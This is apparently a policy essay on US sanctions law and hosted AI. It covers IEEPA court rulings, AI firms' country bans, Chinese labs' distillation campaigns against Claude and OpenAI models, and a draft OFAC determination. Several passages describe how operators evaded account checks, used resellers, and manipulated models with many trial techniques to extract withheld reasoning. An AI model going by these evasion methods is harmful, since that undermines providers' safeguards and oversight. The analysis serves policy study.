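Binance is under investigation again, with Manhattan prosecutors examining whether it violated the Iran sanctions by failing to stop certain transactions. In September 2026 they asked a court to let the government seize $61 million, which they say came from black-market sales of Iranian oil, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Justice Department also says companies used Binance to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran, according to Bonk's *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5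 billion in crypto* (2026).

The $1.5 billion is more than twice what OFAC counted in the first Binance case, and it involves a different way around sanctions. The first case mostly involved people whose phone numbers, documents or internet addresses placed them in sanctioned countries. Companies acting for Iran can have offices and bank accounts elsewhere, so they would pass a location check. Catching them requires knowing who owns them and where their money goes, which takes far more work than blocking an address.

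Binance is still under a court-ordered monitor (Daodu, 2026, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*), and the Justice Department is reviewing whether the company has complied with the 2023 settlement. In June, Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff had already asked the Treasury and Justice departments how they were overseeing Binance, citing reports that it had ties to members of the Trump administration (Law360, *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*). Prosecutors have not charged Binance or any of its employees in the new investigation, which may end without charges. Binance says it is strengthening its controls and will cooperate.

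## Court limits on sanctions law: WeChat, TikTok and Tornado Cash

The software companies and cryptocurrency exchanges that OFAC penalized settled their cases, so no judge had to decide how far OFAC's authority goes. Most of the rulings that limit sanctions law come from lawsuits by users. Between 2020 and 2024, users of WeChat, TikTok and Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, persuaded federal courts to block or reject restrictions based on IEEPA. The judges' reasoning would affect a ban on AI services, though none of these cases involved AI.

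### What IEEPA does not allow

IEEPA gives the President power over transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Congress made exceptions for personal communications, humanitarian donations, information and travel, which the President may not regulate or prohibit "directly or indirectly".

The exception for personal communications has been in the statute since 1977. It covers mail, telegrams, telephone calls and other personal messages that do not transfer anything of value. A chatbot user would struggle to rely on it because she is exchanging messages with a company's product and, if she has a subscription, paying the company.

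The exception for information is called the Berman Amendment, after Congressman Howard Berman. Congress added it in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. Courts had allowed such measures because they considered the effect on speech incidental to a trade embargo. In 1994 Congress extended the exception to information in any format or medium. It now protects the import and export of "information or informational materials", commercial or not, including films, artworks and news wire feeds.

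The exception, as OFAC defines it in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, leaves out material that is subject to certain export controls and not publicly available, as well as information covered by the espionage laws. The Berman Amendment would therefore probably not protect a chatbot's answer that contained controlled technology for a machine tool.

### An answer that does not exist yet

OFAC also reads the exception as excluding material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". On this reading, the exception covers an American publisher selling Iranians an existing novel, but not paying an author in Tehran an advance for a new one or helping her write it. It does cover prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though they include issues that do not exist yet.

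In 2003 OFAC applied this rule to scholarly publishing, telling the engineers' association IEEE that it needed a license to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general license for publishing, so no court ruled on their objection. The license permits advances for unwritten works and collaboration with their authors, but OFAC did not withdraw its interpretation of the exception.

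The rule reached a court in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the criminal case of a chemical engineer who had supplied Iranian companies with planning software for the chemical industry. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, deferred to OFAC's reading and held that OFAC may not restrict mass-produced material but may restrict "custom-made materials crafted to suit the unique specifications of a particular purchaser".

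On that test, most chatbot answers seem to fall outside the exception. If an Iranian factory manager asks a model to rewrite his production schedule, the model produces a new schedule specifically for him. If that answer were exempt because it consists of words, a consultant's report would be exempt too, and OFAC's ban on consulting for Iranian companies would cover very little.

An AI provider would reply that the words "fully created" are not in the statute. The government cited the rule in one of the TikTok cases, and the judge found that it went beyond the statute's plain meaning. *Amirnazmi* also rested on deference to OFAC, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. *Loper Bright* did not overturn older rulings, so *Amirnazmi* still binds courts in the Third Circuit, but judges elsewhere can interpret the exception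 themselves.

The provider's case is strongest for requests like "What is inflation?", because everyone who asks gets much the same answer, and weakest for an agent that edits a customer's own files. OFAC has the better argument for most paid business use, but its rule is easier to challenge now than in 2011.

Legion LegalTech made a version of the provider's argument when it sued in June 2026 over the order restricting Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review cites five paragraphs of the complaint on informational materials and describes Fable and its answers as "arguably" covered. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the authority granted by both IEEPA and ECRA.

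Legion's argument had two problems. Fable existed in full when Commerce sent its letter, but users receive only its answers, which do not exist until somebody asks. Commerce had also based the order on ECRA, which has no Berman Amendment. The suit ended before the judge considered any of this.

### WeChat and the First Amendment

On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed orders under IEEPA against two Chinese apps. Executive Order 13943 prohibited "transactions" relating to WeChat, a messaging and payment app, without defining the word. The Commerce Department later listed six kinds of transaction, including distributing the app through an app store, according to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020).

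WeChat's American users, not the company, brought *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all six prohibitions while the case continued, shortly before they were due to take effect.

Beeler relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. WeChat had 19 million users in the United States, and many Chinese speakers had no real substitute for it. GBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) reported that she accepted that the government's security interest was significant, but found "scant" evidence that banning the app for everyone would serve it. The government had narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off official devices.

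The Justice Department asked Beeler to suspend the injunction during its appeal and gave her more evidence about security (Goldman, 2020, *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*). She refused, and so did the appeals court.

### TikTok and the word "indirectly"

The order against TikTok led Commerce to prohibit five kinds of transaction, including app-store distribution, web hosting and the use of TikTok's code in other products. Commerce stressed that these were dealings between businesses and that no American would break the law by watching a video. But TikTok could not work without those services, so the prohibitions would have made it unavailable to its 100 million American users.

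Two courts blocked the prohibitions. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the app-store ban on September 27, the day it was due to start. Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued a nationwide injunction on October 30 in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), at the request of three people who made a living from their videos. Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions on December 7.

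Both judges relied on IEEPA's exceptions and did not decide the First Amendment claims. TikTok's videos resemble the films and artworks that the Berman Amendment lists. In his December 2020 opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (D.D.C.), Nichols found that the prohibitions probably also violated the exception for personal communications. The government argued that users' messages were valuable to TikTok. Nichols answered that only value exchanged between the people communicating counts, because telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress had plainly meant to protect.

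The judges disagreed about when a ban regulates information "indirectly". Nichols looked at the government's purpose. In his example, closing the *New York Times* because it was smuggling drugs might affect the news only incidentally, but cutting off its banks and ink suppliers to stop the news would regulate information indirectly. Commerce's own memorandum gave two aims, keeping Americans' data out of China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States, and both concerned information.

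Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect. She reasoned that Congress had added the Berman Amendment because courts had been excusing "incidental" burdens, so the government could not defend the ban by pointing to its commercial aims. When the government warned that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress had already created one. Jeydel and Egan (2021) used the phrase in the title of *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*.

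The choice of test could decide a challenge to a ban on AI services. Suppose Treasury barred Americans from selling any hosted model to customers in Russia, to weaken the Russian arms industry. Under Nichols' test, the ban would probably survive, because the lost tutoring and translation would be side effects. Under Beetlestone's test, a judge would have to ask how much protected information the ban stopped, which might be little if most answers count as custom-made.

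Under the purpose test, Treasury would take a legal risk if it justified the ban by saying that the model's answers were dangerous, because it would be naming information as its target, as Commerce did with TikTok. Treasury would be safer naming the computing work that the service performs, or limiting the ban to answers that contain export-controlled technology.

No appeals court decided which test is right. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, and the government dropped its appeals.

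### Congress and speech-based services

IEEPA's exceptions limit only what the President can do under IEEPA. In April 2024 Congress passed a separate law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. TikTok could not invoke the Berman Amendment against this law, so it relied on the First Amendment. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, mainly because of the data TikTok collected on 170 million Americans. President Trump repeatedly put off enforcement, and in January 2026 a joint venture controlled by mostly American investors took over the app's US business.

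The Supreme Court's TikTok decision weakens Judge Beeler's WeChat ruling as a precedent, though the two bans differed. Congress let TikTok continue under a new owner and built a longer record than Commerce did in 2020. A statute that barred providing hosted AI to a hostile country would therefore be much harder to challenge than an executive order with the same effect.

A ban on serving foreign users also changes who may have First Amendment rights. A student in Tehran has none in an American court, but an American company that wants to answer her questions may have some. The company would first have to show that a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to conclude that they are at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

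Courts have ruled both ways in cases about human speakers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed terrorist groups expert advice, even training in settling disputes peacefully. In July 2025, in *Smith v. Trump*, a federal judge in Maine blocked part of an IEEPA order against the International Criminal Court. The order barred Americans from providing services to the court's prosecutor, and two human rights advocates wanted to keep advising him. The judge found that the order probably restricted more speech than necessary, because it covered work unrelated to the cases the government objected to.

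The advocates in Maine were Americans with their own views to express. A company that provides legal or medical answers to civilians might resemble them more than one that sells a general assistant to an arms manufacturer.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Tornado Cash consists of programs called smart contracts, which run automatically on a public blockchain. A user sends, for example, 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether to a shared pool and receives a secret key. The user can later use the key to withdraw 100 units to a different wallet. If many people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in August 2022 OFAC added it to the sanctions list.

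Two years before OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, its developers had given up the power to change or remove at least 20 of its programs, including the pools. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that OFAC could not block those programs.

The court reasoned that IEEPA lets the President block property, that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money after OFAC's listing.

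Treasury cited its regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The appeals court found that the programs were neither. It reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and here a user dealt only with code. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but the appeals court noted that a vending machine, unlike the programs, has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. The court defined services as human effort on someone's behalf, such as labor or advice, and considered the programs tools that people use in performing a service.

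Published model weights resemble Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts in that the developer can't switch them off once people have downloaded them. The comparison is not exact, because each copy sits on a computer that somebody owns, and the developer usually keeps a copyright, which the court accepted as property. OFAC could presumably freeze a listed foreign developer's copyright, but this would not disable any copies. Published weights also exist in full before anyone downloads them, so they have a stronger claim to the Berman Amendment's exemption than a hosted model's answers.

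A hosted model resembles the vending machine, because the provider runs it, charges for it, and can refuse a customer or turn it off. A provider would have a weak argument that it sells no service in the court's sense because no person writes the answers. The court distinguished the abandoned programs from ones that an operator controls and uses to fulfill an agreement. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* also doubts that the ruling would help organizations that keep some control over their networks. A ban on AI services would apply to the American provider's conduct, so OFAC would not need to treat the model as anybody's property. OFAC would still need a foreign interest in the transaction, which a foreign customer's contract should supply.

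Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025 and argued that the lawsuit was over. The trial court still ruled in April that the listing was unlawful and barred Treasury from enforcing it. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to violate sanctions.

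### The tariff ruling

The most important recent decision on IEEPA is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

The Court's tariff ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for an ordinary services ban. IEEPA expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions, and the Court cited this as an example of what the statute allows. No earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs, as the Court noted, but Presidents have used it to ban services for decades. The ruling could matter if Treasury tried to sell permission, because a license that let an AI company serve Russian customers in return for a share of its revenue would look much like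 a tax.

Three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, went further. They would require clear authorization from Congress before a President uses a statute for something of vast economic importance, even in an emergency. A company could cite their opinion against a ban on selling AI to *all* foreigners, which would have no precedent under IEEPA. To win on that ground, it would need two more votes, and the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine was unnecessary to decide the case.

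The tariff case also shows that challengers may wait a long time for relief. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. WeChat and TikTok users, by contrast, obtained relief before the bans took effect.

A hosted AI user who sues might also win relief only for herself. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally go no further than the plaintiffs need. Beetlestone had justified her nationwide order partly because the three creators needed their followers on TikTok, but a company such as Legion could do its work if the government restored only its own access.

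### Which limits apply to export controls

| Limit | Services ban under IEEPA | Export control under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for informational materials | Applies | Does not apply, but BIS's rules exclude published information |
| Exception for personal communications | Applies | Does not apply |
| Foreign interest in property | Required | Not required |
| First Amendment | Applies | Applies |
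| Review under the Administrative Procedure Act | Available | Mostly unavailable |

BIS's exclusion for published information protects some of the same material as the Berman Amendment, but BIS created most of the exclusion by regulation and could narrow it, whereas only Congress can narrow the Berman Amendment. Exporters had a better claim to the Berman Amendment's protection for most of the years from 2001 to 2018, when the EAR rested on IEEPA after an older export statute had lapsed. ECRA ended that reliance on IEEPA.

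The last row of the table, on judicial review, may matter most in practice. The TikTok and Tornado Cash plaintiffs all sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. Nichols also faulted Commerce for never considering whether the sale of TikTok, then under negotiation, would solve the problem. But ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from this kind of review.

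A company that challenges an export control must therefore rely mainly on the Constitution or argue that BIS clearly exceeded its statutory authority. Beetlestone noted that courts can hear the second kind of claim even when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, though judges usually require a clear violation. Legion had included a claim under the Act, and the government would presumably have asked the judge to dismiss it because the Act did not apply.

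## AI companies' own country bans

The limits courts have placed on sanctions law apply only to the government. A private company can refuse foreign customers for almost any reason, and the leading American AI developers refuse to serve anyone in mainland China, even though no US sanctions program bans services to the whole country. Since February 2026, some of them have published counts of the prohibited use they detected, which are the most direct evidence of leakage from hosted AI.

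### Who may not have an account

OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may block or suspend anyone who uses its services from elsewhere. In June 2024, the list excluded mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and OpenAI told developers in unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from July 9. Their requests had evidently been getting through until then. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered the developers cheap or free access to their own models. Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

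Anthropic's restrictions already covered companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as RTÉ reported in September 2025, but some kept using its models through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

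OFAC's 50 percent rule counts only the stakes of blocked persons, whereas Anthropic's counts the stakes of any company headquartered in a region it does not serve. As worded, Anthropic's rule covers Volvo Cars, because Geely of Hangzhou owns most of it, though no US law stops an American company from selling a chatbot to a Swedish carmaker. A Singapore start-up owned directly by a few Chinese citizens falls outside Anthropic's 50 percent test, since its owners are not companies, but Anthropic might still decide that it is under Chinese control.

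Google offers its Gemini API only in a list of regions, which also leaves out mainland China. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published an ownership rule like Anthropic's.

Providers mostly check customers' locations, using their IP addresses and sometimes phone numbers or bank cards. Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. These checks don't show who owns a company, so enforcing the ownership rule depends largely on what customers disclose and what investigators find.

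A user who breaks these rules loses her account. No agency fines her, and to sue for breach of contract, the provider would first have to find her, when she may be in another country and using a false name. Losing an account matters much less to someone who can open another the same day than to a business that has built a product on the model.

### Campaigns to copy the models

Most of the published counts concern distillation, which developers often do legitimately. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object to competitors distilling their models without permission, which the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described in Senate testimony in April as a breach of the companies' terms of service.

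Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each.

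Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and information from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is strong evidence that someone was collecting answers systematically. However, Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

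In September Anthropic (2026) reported further campaigns, this time by seven Chinese labs.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
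| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, even though Anthropic had announced new detection tools and stricter account checks in February. Better detection probably explains some of the increase. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, so Anthropic could see that something was wrong without knowing anyone's nationality.

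Not all of these exchanges were training data. Zhipu had about 3 million exchanges with Claude in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its own research and infrastructure. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A country ban has little effect on a buyer who doesn't need an account.

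OpenAI has published fewer numbers. In February it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a later effort, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the reasoning that its models produce before answering and that OpenAI withholds from users. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating the models through ordinary requests, without breaking into any system.

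Google has reported that unnamed private companies and researchers frequently try to copy Gemini, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. The Decoder reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

### What the countermeasures achieved

Distillers value a model's reasoning more than its final answers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic ran a test by training models on output from Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI ran a similar experiment and found that full reasoning generally gave better results on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

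Both companies have therefore concentrated on protecting the reasoning. Anthropic's main change, called preserved thinking, stops API users from altering earlier parts of a conversation once the model has reasoned about them. Anthropic introduced this for accounts created from August 31, 2026, and applied it to all accounts with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. It also uses programs called classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first extraction attempt.

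Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new safeguards reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company's more precise claim that the number of reasoning tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower".

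That is a large reduction, but it may not be enough. If the 90 percent figure also applied to exchanges, Alibaba would still have had 15 million, about as many as the February report attributed to all three labs combined. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The estimate also covers only distillers that Anthropic can recognize, so it has the same weakness as the cryptocurrency exchanges' counts of Iranian customers.

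OpenAI tested its defenses with six AI models that tried to extract protected reasoning. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that their success rate fell from 22.9 percent to 0.9 percent for reasoning in the current request, and from 54 percent to 0.2 percent for reasoning in earlier requests. A persistent lab could still extract some reasoning at these rates. Anthropic describes a lab that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign with the few that had worked.

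According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also says it bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, often a whole network at once. A steady weekly count may mean that OpenAI catches most of the accounts, or that the operators replace them as quickly as it closes them.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $5 per million tokens, a common price for text sent to a leading model, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. A provider that voluntarily enforces a ban loses this revenue to any competitor that does not.

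The safeguards also affect other customers. Anthropic says the classifiers' false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, so a developer who sends a million ordinary requests a month could have up to about 1,000 blocked and still be charged for them. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* warns that programs that shorten long conversations to save tokens may need rewriting. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized in June for giving Fable 5 some safeguards that users could not see. The company now tells users when it moves a flagged request to a weaker model.

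These defenses also push distillers toward less protected models. Zhipu first tried to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because of its cyber safeguards. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

### How much the Chinese labs gained

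Few replies from the accused companies are on record. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation in material published with a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It wrote that its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers by OpenAI's models, so any learning from those models was indirect. This may well be true of that model, but it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic described a year later.

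Some of the disagreement is about whether distillation is wrong at all. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers are in an awkward position because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

There are also good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of the Chinese labs' progress. The February total for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, is tiny for a lab that trains on trillions of words. Anthropic's benchmark test compares two kinds of distillation, so it does not measure how the student model would have done without either. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports chip controls, and in February it argued that the Chinese labs' rapid progress did not show the controls were failing, because much of that progress came from American models. The labs could have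 benefited from both distillation and good engineering, and no published figures separate their effects.

The best outside evidence is the delay of a Chinese model after the defenses improved. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Limits on renting chips could now push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and they also threaten to slow Moonshot's releases.

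If this source is right, distillation mattered a lot to Zhipu, because losing it disrupted the schedule of the company's most important product. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and large models are often late for other reasons. That same week Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs as well as some models with two to three trillion parameters.

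### Ordinary users in barred countries

Most people who get around the bans are not trying to train a model. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on research by Zilan Qian to describe a gray market in mainland China whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Intermediaries open accounts in bulk and resell access, and they have found ways past every check the American companies use, including identity checks. Customers can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price.

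Resellers can charge so little partly because they use up free trial credits, share one subscription among several people, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, so a student who uses Claude for her homework through a reseller may be supplying data for distillation. Resellers treat lost accounts as a business expense, and no action a provider takes against a single account affects the student much.

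No provider has published an estimate of how many people in barred countries use its models. The closest thing to a measurement is a 2024 paper by Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy, who trained a program to recognize words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on preprints (papers posted before peer review). They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about one preprint in eight by August 2023. The rate was higher in countries where OpenAI barred access, including China and Russia, than in other countries.

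Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to use ChatGPT, so the paper also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in those with restrictions. The method detects writing style, not account use, so a co-author or editor abroad may have done some of the polishing. The data also predate OpenAI's 2024 cutoff and identity checks. Still, the result suggests that the ban did not keep most determined users out.

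Some people use barred models without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept copies for training. One customer, who probably had ties to the Chinese military, was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Another worked with data from an agency of Russia's defense ministry.

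Over ten days Moonshot sent almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which looks like ordinary use. A query limit or a location check would have missed these accounts. Anthropic had to link them to one another before it could see what they were doing.

### When a few prompts are enough

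A distiller needs many responses, so a provider that blocks 99 percent of its requests seriously hinders it. The same block rate is much less useful against someone who needs only one good answer, such as how to exploit a flaw. If each attempt has a one percent chance of getting through, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Bans would interrupt the attempts, but the person could start again with another account.

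OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes people with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. In another case, from February 2026, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's country ban should have kept all these users out, but OpenAI found them only by reviewing their conversations.

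Some attackers use AI more heavily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of its September report, covers suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals and spyware companies. ThePrint quotes its finding that AI carried out or directed the work in most of the operations, often as several agents working together, while humans mainly oversaw them. Such agents send many requests over days or weeks, which gives the provider time to notice and stop them, though possibly not before they have attacked some of their targets.

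Apart from one distillation case, the misuse cases in the report involved Claude models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. It may have missed some, but the contrast with 190 million exchanges on its public models is large. An approved list of customers seems to keep out far more than a list of barred countries, though the provider has to give up most of its market.

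### Steps toward legal force

These private bans have little legal support beyond contract law. According to the legal research group LawAI, trade secret law fits distillation badly because it protects a secret only if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. LawAI adds that the case would be different if distillers obtained reasoning that the provider keeps private. Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's account of the July campaign describe this kind of extraction, so the companies may now have a better claim than they did in February.

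ASIS International reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo naming China as a source of distillation campaigns. The government promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that it had committed only to exploring measures. Alibaba's campaign was under way within weeks, and Anthropic complained about it to lawmakers in June.

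Officials considered stronger steps. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. A listing might have had little effect on distillation, since BIS has not usually treated the use of a hosted program as an export. Trump officials also threatened sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Semafor. If OFAC put a lab on its sanctions list, no American provider could lawfully serve it.

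Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the government had done neither by mid-October. Zhou describes two proposals in Congress that address the opposite flow, from China to the United States. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. A section of the Senate's annual defense bill would do much the same for the Defense Department and would also cover models distilled from Chinese ones. Neither proposal would make it illegal to use Claude or ChatGPT from Beijing.

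The companies disagree about how much help they need. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that stopping distillation was ultimately a technical question. But in November, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls. David Sacks has suggested that good corporate defenses could reduce the need for immediate government action on Chinese open models. That would require every major provider to have such defenses, as Zhipu's switch away from Fable shows.

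## What a services prohibition on a hosted AI model would look like

Treasury could give legal force to American AI developers' bans on users in certain countries with a document of about two pages. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*, which restricted IT services to Russia in June 2024, is that short. Treasury could extend the restrictions on Russia to hosted AI models under the same order. For China, the President would probably have to declare a new emergency under IEEPA and sign a new order.

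### A draft determination

A determination covering the most capable hosted models might have six clauses:

1. No US person may supply access to a covered model, directly or indirectly, to a barred person.
2. A covered model is a hosted AI model that, in published government tests, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software with little human help. Coverage ends when anyone can download a model that does equally well.
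3. Barred persons are people and organizations in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, the two governments, and companies elsewhere in which owners based in those countries hold at least 50 percent. Local companies that Americans own or control are exempt.
4. Selling through a reseller or cloud platform counts as indirect supply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a barred person will receive the access.
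5. General licenses permit ordinary chat, defensive security work, medicine and journalism.
6. OFAC will not penalize a provider that carries out a published list of checks and reports any violation within 30 days of finding it.

Iran, Cuba and North Korea are missing because existing sanctions already ban most services to them.

Clause 2 sets a standard for restricting models. Commerce published none when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes two possible tests. A capability test applies to any model that can do something dangerous. Officials can run it easily, but it would catch nearly every leading model. An incremental-risk test applies only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do. That keeps restrictions rare, but officials would have to know what rival models worldwide can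 do.

The draft applies the incremental test by comparing a hosted model only with downloadable models, since a barred user can get those regardless of U.S. restrictions. Anthropic argued in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the draft, that argument would be a reason to cover GPT-5.5 as well.

Leading Chinese open models trail the American frontier by about eight months, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a spring 2026 memo from the think tank IAPS. If that lag held, a model would stay covered for roughly eight months, giving software makers that long to fix the flaws it can find. Hoefer also gives the best argument for the wider test, that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. OFAC could cover new models provisionally during testing, but providers would then face a restriction before seeing the evidence for it, as Anthropic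 did.
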